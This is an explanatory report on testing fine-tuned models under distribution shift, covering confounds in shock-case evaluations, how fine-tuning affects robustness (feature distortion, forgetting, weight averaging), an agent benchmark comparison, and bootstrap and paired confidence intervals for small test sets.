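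A model that gave every Boston patient a probability of disease close to 100% would have an ECE near 0.76, because 76.3% of them did not have the disease. Another of Eniolade's results is consistent with this. Eniolade also had each model output a set of possible diagnoses, built to include the right one 90% of the time. In Boston, the logistic regression gave exactly one diagnosis per patient and was right for 23.7% of them, which is the share who had the disease. Most of the models may have predicted disease for nearly everyone. This could also explain why AUROC was close to 0.5, since a model can't rank patients to whom it gives the same score, and the recalibration method used for four of the five models tends to produce such ties.

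The missing inputs may have contributed, because filling in values typical of a mostly ill population could raise everyone's score. But they are unlikely to explain everything. The models still had each patient's creatinine level, a blood measurement, and Eniolade determined which Boston patients had the disease with an equation based on creatinine, age and sex, so ranking the patients by creatinine alone should have worked quite well.

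Differences in measurement may also explain why the models classified the Boston patients as ill. For example, the Indian data record blood urea, while the Boston data record blood urea nitrogen, which has lower values for the same patient. That mismatch would tend to make the Boston patients look healthier, so it can't be the reason, but other mismatches might be. The definition of the disease also differed. The Indian data used recorded diagnoses, while the Boston data used an estimate of kidney function during one hospital stay, which a temporary kidney injury could lower in someone without chronic disease.

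The cohort therefore fails both of the roadmap's conditions, because the variables and the outcome definition both changed. Eniolade discloses most of this and presents the Boston data, a small sample released for workshops, as an illustration of distribution shift and not as an estimate of clinical performance. The results show that these models would be unsafe to use on data prepared this way, but not how they would perform on Boston patients with complete and matching records.

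### Exposure to the shock

A shock score can also be misleadingly high because of *exposure*, which means that the model has trained on data like the shock cases. Such a model may do well because it has learned about that particular shock, and still fail in a different one.

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) studied this in models that identify white blood cells in microscope images. They used four public datasets made with different scanners or cameras. For each of 15 pretrained image models, they trained a simple classifier on one dataset, Acevedo, and tested it on the other three. The score was macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cells and false alarms, averaged over the cell types. Every model scored at least 0.98 on Acevedo, but scores fell by 34% to 72% on the other datasets.

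DinoBloom, a family of models built for blood cells, was hard to test fairly because its developers had trained it on three of the four datasets, all but Acevedo. One of the three was hard to spot because the developers had listed it under an anonymous name. Training on a dataset did not guarantee a high rank on it, however. The largest DinoBloom model ranked first on Acevedo but tenth of 15 on MLL23, which was in its training data.

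To measure the effect of exposure directly, Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned a general image model that had no specialised blood-cell training on labelled images from one scanner, Matek. They then trained a new classifier on Acevedo, as before, and tested it on the other datasets. Macro-F1 rose by 0.281 on Matek, from 0.497 to 0.778. It rose by 0.148 on MLL23, from 0.614 to 0.761, though the fine-tuning images included none from that dataset's scanner. If MLL23 is a fair comparison, about half of the gain on Matek came from getting better at recognising blood cells in general, and the rest was specific to the Matek scanner.

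The full set of runs, in which they fine-tuned on each of the three datasets in turn, shows why one comparison isn't enough.

| Fine-tuned on | Gain on Matek | Gain on MLL23 | Gain on Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matek | 0.317 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| MLL23 | 0.278 | 0.246 | 0.198 |
| Raabin | 0.101 | 0.061 | 0.321 |

The model fine-tuned on Matek gained slightly more on Raabin, which it had not seen, than on Matek. If Sharma and Tapadiva had chosen Raabin as their unexposed scanner, they would have found no benefit from exposure. Some datasets have more room for improvement, so it is fairer to read down the columns, keeping the test dataset fixed and varying the training data. Exposure raised the gain by 0.128 on Matek, 0.121 on MLL23 and 0.059 on Raabin, compared with the average gain from fine-tuning on the other two datasets. The paper gives no intervals for these differences. It also notes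 that the fine-tuning taught the model the task and the scanner together, so the experiment doesn't prove that exposure inflated DinoBloom's scores.

If the fine-tuning data in the invented example included records from an earlier crash, part of the 5-point shock gain might come from knowledge of that crash, and the gain in a new kind of crisis could be smaller. The sixty test cases would then no longer meet the definition of shock cases.

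### The traces that editing leaves

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by making shock cases themselves. They change one fact in an ordinary case, keep everything else the same, and work out the new answer. But a model may react to signs of the editing instead of the changed fact.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, show this with tests of whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. One passage names the director, and another gives the director's birthplace. A test designer can break the link between them by replacing the director's name in the second passage only. A good system should then give the passages a lower score. However, the new name may not fit the other details in the second passage, and a system could detect that without connecting the two passages.

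To separate these reactions, Han and colleagues built three versions of each case:

- version A is the original;
- version B has the new name in both passages, so the text has changed but the chain still works;
- version D has the new name only in the second passage, so the chain is broken.

The usual test score is the share of cases in which a system rates A above D, so it combines both reactions. The *chain effect* is the share in which it rates B above D, minus 0.5. The *edit effect* is the share in which it rates A above B, minus 0.5. A system that responded only to the chain would have an edit effect of zero.

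One simple system scored a nearly perfect 0.970 on the usual test. On the subset of cases that passed further checks, its chain effect was −0.025 (interval −0.080 to 0.031), so there was no sign that it detected the broken chain. All the systems trained on the task had large edit effects on these cases, ranking the original above the edited but intact version 81% to 94% of the time. In a later analysis of 2,214 cases from another dataset, a scorer that rated how natural each passage's wording was, without comparing passages, reached 0.997 on the usual test.

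Despite these results, the systems may have been sensitive to the chain. When Han and colleagues arranged the edits so that each edited passage appeared equally often in intact and broken chains, all 11 systems in that analysis still tended to prefer the intact ones. But a program that only checked whether two names matched got the maximum score, so this preference doesn't show that the systems reasoned. The chain effect can also depend on the number of edits. Version B has two edited passages and version D has only one. On a separate set of 122 cases, adding a second edit to the broken version changed the simple system's chain effect from −0.205 to 0.180.

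A large set of edited records can also contain few independent cases. In one of the datasets, 436 edited records fell into 30 groups that shared no documents with each other, and one group contained 76% of the records.

An evaluator who adds a sentence about a sudden rise in interest rates to a set of loan files should also make a second version of the files, with a sentence that is just as long and surprising but doesn't change the right answer. If the fine-tuned model does badly on both versions, the rise in interest rates is probably not the cause.

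### Telling a failure under shift from other problems

Several other problems can lower a shock score, and evaluators can check for most of them without collecting more shock cases.

Missing inputs are the easiest to check. The evaluator removes the same inputs from the ordinary cases, fills them in the same way and scores the model again. In the kidney study, this would mean replacing the seven inputs for the 61 internal patients. If AUROC stayed close to 1.00, the missing inputs alone could not have caused the fall in Boston. A similar check works for prevalence. Keeping all 23 internal patients without the disease and drawing seven of the 38 with it would roughly match the Boston proportions. Repeating the draw many times would show how far accuracy and calibration move when only prevalence changes.

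To check whether the labels have changed meaning, the evaluator can apply both definitions to the same cases and count the disagreements. For written scenarios, two experts can answer each case separately without seeing the official answer. If they disagree, the case may not have one right answer, and it is unfair to count it against a model.

It is harder to rule out that the shock cases are simply more difficult. Fine-tuning another copy on shock data, as in Calderon and colleagues' target drop, would help but usually needs more data than a shock provides. Human experts could also try the same cases. Suppose that in the invented example they got 57 of the 60 ordinary cases right and 45 of the 60 shock cases. Their accuracy would fall by 20 points, and the fine-tuned model's 25-point drop would look much less like a special weakness. The comparison is imperfect because a crash can confuse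 experts too.

Looking at which shock cases the model gets wrong can also help explain why it fails. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes dividing an external dataset into subgroups by how similar its patients are to those in the development data. If a model fails even on patients who closely resemble its training cases, unfamiliar inputs are an unlikely explanation, and a changed label or measurement becomes more likely. If it fails only on unfamiliar patients, the cause could be the shift, or those cases could be harder. With sixty cases, the subgroups would be small, so the result could only suggest what to investigate next.

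Good shock results also need checking, because the shock may have been too mild to test robustness. van Amsterdam argues that a real change in the mix of patients should usually affect either discrimination or calibration. When a model diagnoses a disease from the symptoms it causes, calibration should change and discrimination should stay the same, while the reverse should happen when a model forecasts an outcome from a patient's present condition. If neither changes, the two settings were probably not very different, and the test provides little evidence about robustness. The evidence for this pattern comes mostly from forecasting models, since only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies van Amsterdam analysed were of diagnostic models.

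## What does fine-tuning do to performance under shift?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights only to reduce its errors on the fine-tuning examples, so errors on other kinds of cases don't affect the adjustment. Accuracy on ordinary cases usually rises, because those cases resemble the examples. Researchers have seen accuracy on shock cases rise by less, stay the same or fall. They have proposed several mechanisms for these outcomes, and a remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another.

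### Cues that only work in the fine-tuning data

Spurious cues, such as the branch that handled a loan application, can raise accuracy on ordinary cases, and even weak ones help when there are many. Suppose a loan file contains 100 independent cues, each of which alone gives the right answer 59% of the time. If the noise in each cue follows a normal distribution, a model that adds them all up will be right about 99% of the time. If a crash then breaks the link between half of the cues and the right answer, accuracy drops to 88%, and if it breaks every link, accuracy falls to chance. Neither drop could be predicted from the model's accuracy on ordinary cases.

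Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, use a similar simplified model to explain why fine-tuning might make image classifiers easier to attack. They then tested 231 fine-tuned models, many repeatedly during training. On Caltech256, a set of everyday-object photos, several fine-tuning methods brought accuracy on unaltered images to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on images that an attacker had subtly altered rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the models first adapted useful pretrained features and later learned predictive but fragile ones.

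DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in six styles: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. To test distribution shift, researchers fine-tuned each model on one style and tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose early in training and levelled off below ordinary accuracy. After training had converged, both accuracies declined slightly, which looks like ordinary overfitting. The fragile cues that helped an attacker apparently did little harm when only the style changed.

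This is good evidence that shifted accuracy need not fall as ordinary accuracy rises. It is weaker evidence about crashes, because a cue may survive a change in drawing style but not a change in economic conditions. In the invented example, the fine-tuned model got seven shock cases wrong that the base model had got right. Those errors could be due to a cue that stopped working or to chance.

### Features that no longer fit the output layer

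In a neural network classifier, the earlier layers compute features, which are numbers summarising the input, and the output layer combines these features into an answer. Kumar and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can harm performance under shift even if the pretrained features are excellent and the data contain no misleading cues. The harm comes from changing the features and the output layer at the same time.

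Suppose a bank wants to score how hard it will be for borrowers to repay. The true score is d + r, where d measures a borrower's debts and r measures the effect of a rise in interest rates. The pretrained model computes the feature pd + qr, where p and q both start at 1, so the feature already equals the true score. The developer adds a new output layer that multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at 0, making the model's output v(pd + qr). All the fine-tuning files come from a period when rates didn't change, so r is 0 in every one.

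1. Because r is always 0, the output on every file is v × p × d. Any values of v and p whose product is 1 fit the files perfectly.
2. Each training step changes p and q in proportion to the inputs they multiply. The input for q is r, which is always 0, so q stays at 1.
3. The weights v and p grow together. If the steps are very small, v² − p² keeps its starting value of −1, so v cannot change without p changing too.
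4. Training settles where vp = 1, which is at v = 0.79 and p = 1.27.
5. The fine-tuned score is therefore d + 0.79r. It is exactly right on ordinary cases, but it understates the effect of a rate rise by 21%.

Stopping early would not help, because v climbs from 0 to 0.79 without reaching the correct value of 1. The direction of the error depends on where v starts. If v had started at 2, it would have ended at about 1.82, and the model would have overstated the effect of a rate rise by 82%.

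*Linear probing* avoids the problem by freezing the features and training only the output layer. In this calculation, p would stay at 1, v would rise to 1, and the score would be right at any interest rate. However, it cannot improve the features, so it usually does worse on ordinary cases when the pretrained features are imperfect.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of the result for two-layer linear networks. Their proof assumes that the output layer starts from random values and that the shifted data vary in directions the training data do not cover. If the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning then has some error under shift throughout training, while linear probing has none. The proof gives a lower bound on this error, and the bound grows with the distance between the output layer's starting and ideal values. As the pretrained features get worse, the bound falls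 and eventually becomes uninformative, so the theory gives no firm prediction for models with poor features.

The proof also suggests a remedy, training the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This is the two-stage variant that scored 90.2% under shift, against 81.8% for standard fine-tuning, with equal accuracy on ordinary images. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the shifted ones from another collection, STL.

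Across ten shifts, standard fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 59.3% on shifted ones. Linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, and the two-stage method did best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Results varied across the individual shifts in a pattern that matches the theory's conditions.

| Training data → shifted data | Fine-tuning, ordinary | Fine-tuning, shifted | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, shifted |
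|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 97.3% | 82.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 97.3% | 92.3% | 91.8% | 82.7% |
| Living-17, good pretrained features | 97.1% | 77.8% | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Living-17, weaker pretrained features | 96% | 71% | 92% | 66% |

In Living-17, the shifted images show new varieties of familiar animals, such as polar bears where the training images showed black bears. Linear probing did better than fine-tuning under shift when the pretrained features were good and the shift was large, but fine-tuning did better when the features were weaker or the new images closely resembled the training images.

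Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved during training. On Living-17, standard fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory predicts less movement for shifted images, but the gap is much smaller than in the simple calculation, where features in the unfamiliar direction don't move at all. The two-stage method moved the features much less, by 0.0011 for ordinary images and 0.0009 for shifted ones. In the satellite images, standard fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images further than those of ordinary ones, contrary to the prediction.

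Li and colleagues later found that, on DomainNet, fine-tuning every weight gave the highest accuracy under shift (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%). Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset, with 55.5% for fine-tuning and 79.7% for linear probing. The difference in pretraining is a likely reason. Kumar and colleagues started from CLIP, which was pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images that included photographs and sketches. They warned that a model pretrained only on ImageNet would have worse features for DomainNet, and that fine-tuning might then outperform linear probing. Li and colleagues used a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

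Nobody has confirmed this explanation by changing only the pretraining, and the studies differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues report each model's best accuracy under shift at any point in training, which a developer could identify only by testing on shifted data. Their test sets also varied with the training style. Models trained on photographs had the lowest shifted accuracy (64%), perhaps because their tests included all of the stranger styles and no photographs.

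The distortion argument applies most directly when a developer attaches a new output layer with random starting values, for example to turn a language model into a classifier of loan files. A language model that answers in text normally keeps its pretrained output layer. Kumar and colleagues also compare two training methods rather than a model before and after fine-tuning, so their results could help a developer choose a method but do not give a shock gain.

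### Forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of abilities that the base model had. It can happen because the model uses the same weights for many tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning changes them to suit one task without protecting the others. The loan calculation did not involve this kind of loss, because the model's new output layer started with no ability.

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured this loss by testing the same models before and after fine-tuning. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, combines eight datasets that share ImageNet's categories but differ in style, viewpoint or image quality, including sketches, cartoons and digitally corrupted photographs. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one dataset, recorded how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated the process with each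 dataset in turn. The average change is the same kind of quantity as the shock gain in the invented example.

The table gives their results for one architecture, with changes in percentage points. The starting accuracies are averages over the eight datasets.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy before | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LoRA | Two-stage method | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
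| ImageNet-1K | 41.8% | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| ImageNet-21K | 56.6% | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6% | −38.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −36.9 | −18.1 |
| LAION-2B | 60.4% | −38.1 | −2.0 | −3.6 | −37.1 | −21.6 |

Full fine-tuning reversed the ranking of the models. The model pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images, started almost 19 points ahead of the one pretrained on ImageNet-1K. After fine-tuning, it was about 21 points behind, at 22.3% against 43.1%. A base model's strong performance can therefore be a poor guide to how well its fine-tuned version will perform under shift.

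The two-stage method barely reduced these large losses, although it had worked well for Kumar and colleagues. This may be because Hwang and colleagues started with models that already had an output layer trained on ImageNet, so there was no random layer to distort the features. The two-stage method addresses a problem that these models mostly did not have, and forgetting is a better explanation for their losses.

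The size of the losses may partly reflect the training settings. Hwang and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and the same number of passes through the data for every model. A rate that suits one model can be too high for another. They also limit their main conclusion to small fine-tuning datasets. Even so, the near-total difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same base model shows that results can depend heavily on the fine-tuning method.

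Whether accuracy rose or fell also depended on the fine-tuning data. With the ImageNet-1K model, full fine-tuning on corrupted photographs raised accuracy on the other seven datasets by 5.9 points on average. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an earlier model had misclassified them, lowered it by 4.0 points.

### Robustness that appears and then fades

These studies mostly compare finished models. In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues tested image models during fine-tuning, after every pass through the training data. Some of the models had trained on JFT, an internal Google collection of 300 million images, before fine-tuning on ImageNet. The shifted images came from ImageNetV2, the close replica of ImageNet; ObjectNet, which contains unusual viewpoints; and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings.

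In the study, effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then declined. By the time training converged, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness, so the extra robustness came from pretraining. Larger models and larger pretraining datasets gave higher peaks.

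At their peak, the pretrained models also correctly classified about 10% of the images that every model in the comparison group got wrong. Fine-tuning to convergence appears to replace some of this ability with the strengths and weaknesses of other ImageNet models.

Accuracy under shift kept rising throughout fine-tuning, so a developer who stopped when effective robustness peaked would have had a model that was more robust by this measure but less accurate on both the ordinary and shifted tests. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high ordinary accuracy, and none worked.

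Those models are now old, and later evidence suggests that performance under shift does not always level off as theirs did. The models of Li and colleagues levelled off similarly, but some in ImageNet-RIB lost more than half of their accuracy on shifted data.

### Methods that preserve robustness

Since the base model often has robustness that fine-tuning removes, one remedy is to put some of the base model back. WiSE-FT, a method from 2022, does this by averaging the weights of the base and fine-tuned models:

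w = (1 − α) × w_base + α × w_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one, and the developer has to choose a value in between. The result is a single model of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute or memory.

In ImageNet-RIB, WiSE-FT improved on full fine-tuning for every model in the table. It turned a loss of 5.5 points into a gain of 1.7 for the ImageNet-21K model. The LAION-2B model still lost 21.6 points, more than half of what it lost under full fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues did slightly better with a "model soup", which averages the base weights with those of three differently fine-tuned versions. With this method, the LAION-2B model lost 17.9 points.

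Other methods limit changes to the model's weights during training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for what the model learned earlier, cut the same model's loss to 12.5 points. Training only a few weights reduced the loss further, to 2.0 points with linear probing and 3.6 with LoRA.

Such small losses may come with smaller gains on the new task. Hwang and colleagues note that methods which train only part of a model typically do worse on that task than full fine-tuning. Their robustness score leaves out accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain there each method gave up. An evaluator needs both the score and that accuracy, because a method that left the model unchanged would score a perfect zero for loss.

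Kumar and colleagues report accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images for several methods on Living-17. Standard fine-tuning scored 97.1% on ordinary images and 77.7% on shifted ones. Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights left ordinary accuracy at 97.1% and raised shifted accuracy to 80.0%. Training the output layer ten times faster than the rest gave 97.2% and 80.4%. The two-stage method gave 97.8% and 82.6%, so in this setting robustness improved without reducing ordinary accuracy. Only a test on market-crash cases could show whether any of these methods would help a language model during a crash.

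### A language model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers trained on examples with correct labels. Developers increasingly fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and training makes successful attempts more likely. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, this way in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in which the model must talk to a simulated user, follow company policy and use software tools to change the right records. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check on the final result.

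Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned models in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The scores are average success rates over 20 attempts at each task.

| Scenario | Tasks | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 104 | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 | 62 | 24 |
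| Car insurance | 100 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 | 58 | 28 |
| Consulting support | 101 | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 | 57 | 30 |
| Retail | 98 | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 | 45 | 16 |
| Banking support | 104 | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 | 69 | 28 |

The average success rate rose in every scenario, but by very different amounts. On 126 of the 507 tasks, about a quarter, the success rate fell. Many of those drops are small enough to be chance, since 20 attempts per task give only a rough estimate.

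This is not a test of robustness, because a scenario counts as a shift only if it differs from the tasks used in fine-tuning, and Milletarì and Kundu do not claim that any of the scenarios does. Differences among the scenarios themselves are not enough. When Milletarì and Kundu discuss "distributional shifts", they mean changes in the spread of success rates after training, not differences between training and test data. The five rows in the invented example are best read as ordinary cases divided by subject.

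The standard errors reported for the gains are about one point in each scenario. Based on the published averages and their errors, randomness in the repeated attempts alone would produce almost exactly the reported figures. The standard errors therefore describe how precisely the study measured the gains on these particular tasks. Gains on new tasks of the same kind are more uncertain, because fine-tuning helped some tasks much more than others.

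Milletarì and Kundu conclude from the comparison that reinforcement fine-tuning mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The base model solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% every time. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of a single attempt, but did not clearly change the share of tasks solved at least once in five or 20 attempts. If the same holds under shock, fine-tuning may help with unfamiliar cases that the base model sometimes gets right and do little for those it never gets right. That is a guess, but an evaluator could check it by running the base model several times on each shock case before fine-tuning.

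Results for a much smaller model on the same benchmark are consistent with this. Reinforcement fine-tuning with LoRA raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 19.9% to 41.9% on retail tasks, where the model already had some success. The rate rose from 1.2% to 2.4% on banking tasks and from 2.3% to 3.4% on consulting tasks.

The benchmark's results also include a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, but not the same model before fine-tuning. The nearest available comparison is the base version of a different model, Qwen3.8-27B. The fine-tuned model scores 1.5 points higher than that model overall and 11 points lower on banking, but because the two have different base models, neither difference measures the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing against different models can also make fine-tuning look robust. If a fine-tuned model beats several older or simpler models during a shock, its lead may come entirely from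 a strong base model. Determining whether fine-tuning helped requires the base model's score on the same shock cases.

### What to expect before testing

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has tested only the ordinary cases and knows that fine-tuning raised accuracy by 20 points. The evaluator can reasonably expect accuracy on the shock cases to rise by less than that, since shifted accuracy tends to level off below ordinary accuracy and every mechanism above favours the familiar data. It is much harder to predict whether accuracy on the shock cases will rise or fall. In ImageNet-RIB, the effect of full fine-tuning on average accuracy on shifted data ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 38.1 points among models with the same architecture.

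A large loss is more plausible if the developer updated every weight on a small, narrow dataset and the base model already handled the shock well. LoRA makes a large loss less likely, though most of the evidence for this comes from images. If the base model was weak on the task in general, or the shock is mild, there is more reason to hope that fine-tuning will help on both ordinary and shock cases.

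The hypothetical base model got half of the shock cases right, so fine-tuning could lower its score or raise it. A 5-point loss, a 5-point gain and a 15-point gain on the shock cases would all be consistent with these studies. The published results vary too much to make up for a small number of shock cases.

The evaluator should plan to look for a loss in performance on the shock cases as well as a gain. It also helps to decide before the test which version of the fine-tuned model to use. A developer may have saved copies from several stages of training, or blended the base and fine-tuned weights in several proportions. If the evaluator picks the version that does best on the sixty shock cases, its score on those cases will probably be too high, because some of its lead will be due to luck. The evaluator should choose the version using a separate set of shock cases, even a small one, so that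 the sixty remain a fair test.

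## Why do sixty cases give wide bootstrap intervals, and are they wide enough?

A test of sixty shock cases can only estimate a model's *true accuracy*, the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of cases of the same kind. With sixty different cases from the same source, the fine-tuned model in the invented example might have got 29 right, or 38, instead of 33. An interval around the score shows how large such differences are likely to be.

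### The standard error of an accuracy

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a test score and the true accuracy. Its formula follows from the fact that each case is simply right or wrong:

1. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If the true accuracy is p, the average result is p.
2. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and has probability p. A wrong answer lies p below it and has probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p).
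3. If the cases are independent, their variances add up, so the number of right answers among n cases has variance np(1 − p).
4. Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Evaluators don't know p, so they usually substitute the observed score. For 33 right out of 60, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60), or 6.4 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, scores from repeated tests follow a normal curve if the tests are large enough, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. This gives an interval of 55% plus or minus 12.6 points, or about 42% to 68%.

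The score has little effect on the interval's width unless it is near 0% or 100%. At 80%, the margin would still be 10.1 points. The number of cases matters more, but the width shrinks only with its square root, so halving the width takes four times as many cases. The evaluator would need 240 shock cases to reduce the margin to 6.3 points, and 960 to reduce it to 3.1.

### Redrawing the test cases

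The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. Ideally the evaluator would repeat the test on fresh cases, but there are none, so the existing sixty stand in for the whole supply. The most common version, the *percentile bootstrap*, works as follows for a single accuracy:

1. Pick one of the sixty cases at random, note whether the model got it right, and put it back.
2. Do this sixty times. Some cases will appear twice or more, and others won't appear at all.
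3. Calculate the accuracy on this redrawn set.
4. Repeat the process many times, perhaps 10,000, and sort the accuracies from lowest to highest.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% bootstrap interval.

For 33 right out of 60, the bootstrap interval runs from about 42% to 67%, though either end may move by one case (1.7 points) from run to run. The formula gives nearly the same interval. Each pick has a 55% chance of landing on a right answer, so the redrawn accuracies have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, as the formula predicts. The interval is wide because sixty cases contain limited information, and switching to the formula would not help.

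### Comparing two models on the same cases

A shock gain is the difference between two models' scores on the same sixty cases. A *paired comparison* looks at both models' answers to each case, which gives four kinds of case: both models are right, both are wrong, only the original model is right, or only the fine-tuned model is right.

| Invented test set | Both models right | Gained | Lost | Both models wrong |
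|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 33 | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Shock cases | 23 | 10 | 7 | 20 |

Score each gained case as +1, each lost case as −1 and the others as 0. The average of these sixty numbers is the gain in accuracy. If g is the share of cases gained and l the share lost, the standard error of the gain is:

SE = √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)

For the shock cases, g is 10/60 and l is 7/60, so the standard error is 6.8 points and the margin is 13.4. The shock gain is +5 points, with an interval from about −8 to +18. For the ordinary cases, the accuracy gain is +20 points and the margin is 12.9, so the interval is from about +7 to +33.

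To get the same intervals by bootstrap, the evaluator repeatedly redraws whole cases, keeping both models' answers to each case together. For each redrawn set, the evaluator records the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the base model's. The middle 95% of these differences runs from about −8 to +18 points for the shock cases and from about +7 to +33 points for the ordinary ones.

Redrawing the cases separately for each model, instead of using the same redrawn cases for both, is a common mistake. It treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated test sets, which widens the margin on the shock gain from 13.4 to 17.8 points and gives an interval from about −13 to +23. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 106 shock cases for each model to match the precision that pairing gives with sixty.

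Pairing helps only because the two models tend to find the same cases easy or hard. Both were right on 23 of the shock cases, whereas two models with the same scores but unrelated results would both be right on only 16 or 17. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on the same case therefore cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

Calculating the narrower interval requires each model's result on every case. Readers who see only "50%" and "55%" in a published table can't tell whether the models disagreed on 17 cases or on 57, so they have to use the wider interval.

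### Why more redraws do not add cases

Lu and colleagues redrew the 54 questions in their control-systems test 10,000 times, but redrawing adds no evidence beyond those 54 questions. More redraws make the ends of the interval vary less from run to run, but its width still depends on the original cases. A million redraws of the sixty shock cases would still give an interval of about −8 to +18.

The problem is easiest to see when the sample is tiny. In *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write and revise programs for predicting how cells respond to drugs. In one experiment, the agent received only prediction scores as feedback in some searches, while in matching searches it also received information on whether its programs used the drug and the dose. Each search took a fair amount of computing, and there were only five matched pairs. The extra feedback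 improved predictions on average, but the paired intervals included zero, and Li, Li and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

With so few pairs, the choice of interval can decide the conclusion. Suppose five hypothetical pairs of searches differ by 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 points in favour of the extra feedback, an average of 3. Every redraw of these numbers averages at least 1, so the percentile bootstrap interval, 1.2 to 5.6, can't include zero. The *paired t interval*, which is wider to allow for estimating the spread from so few numbers, runs from −0.6 to 6.6 and does include zero.

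A simple check supports the more cautious interval. If the extra feedback made no difference, so that each pair was equally likely to favour either side, all five would still favour the same side one time in 16. That is more often than the one time in 20 that a 95% interval is supposed to allow. Five numbers have only 126 distinct redraws, ignoring order, so 10,000 redraws mostly repeat the same sets.

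The paired t interval multiplies the standard error by 2.78 for five pairs but by only 2.00 for sixty, almost the same as the usual 1.96, so using a t interval would barely change the invented results. Sixty right-or-wrong answers can still cause a different problem, which depends on how many are wrong or, in a comparison, how many are discordant.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

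A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If the coverage is lower, the intervals are too narrow, even if they look wide.

Nobody can measure coverage on a real test, because the true accuracy is unknown. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation instead. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 artificial test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), which made 80,000 test sets. They calculated intervals for every set by several methods, with 10,000 redraws for each bootstrap, and counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment five times to check that the results were stable.

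In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. Bootstrap intervals also had coverage well below the stated level in small test sets. The simulations did not include sixty cases, but sixty lies between two of the sizes tested, and coverage generally improved as the test sets grew.

The shortfall in coverage means the interval is only modestly too narrow. On a normal curve, 92.5% coverage corresponds to 1.78 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of 1.96, so a nominal 95% interval with that coverage is about 9% too short. If the interval for the invented shock gain had the same fault, correcting it would change the range from −8 to +18 points to about −10 to +20.

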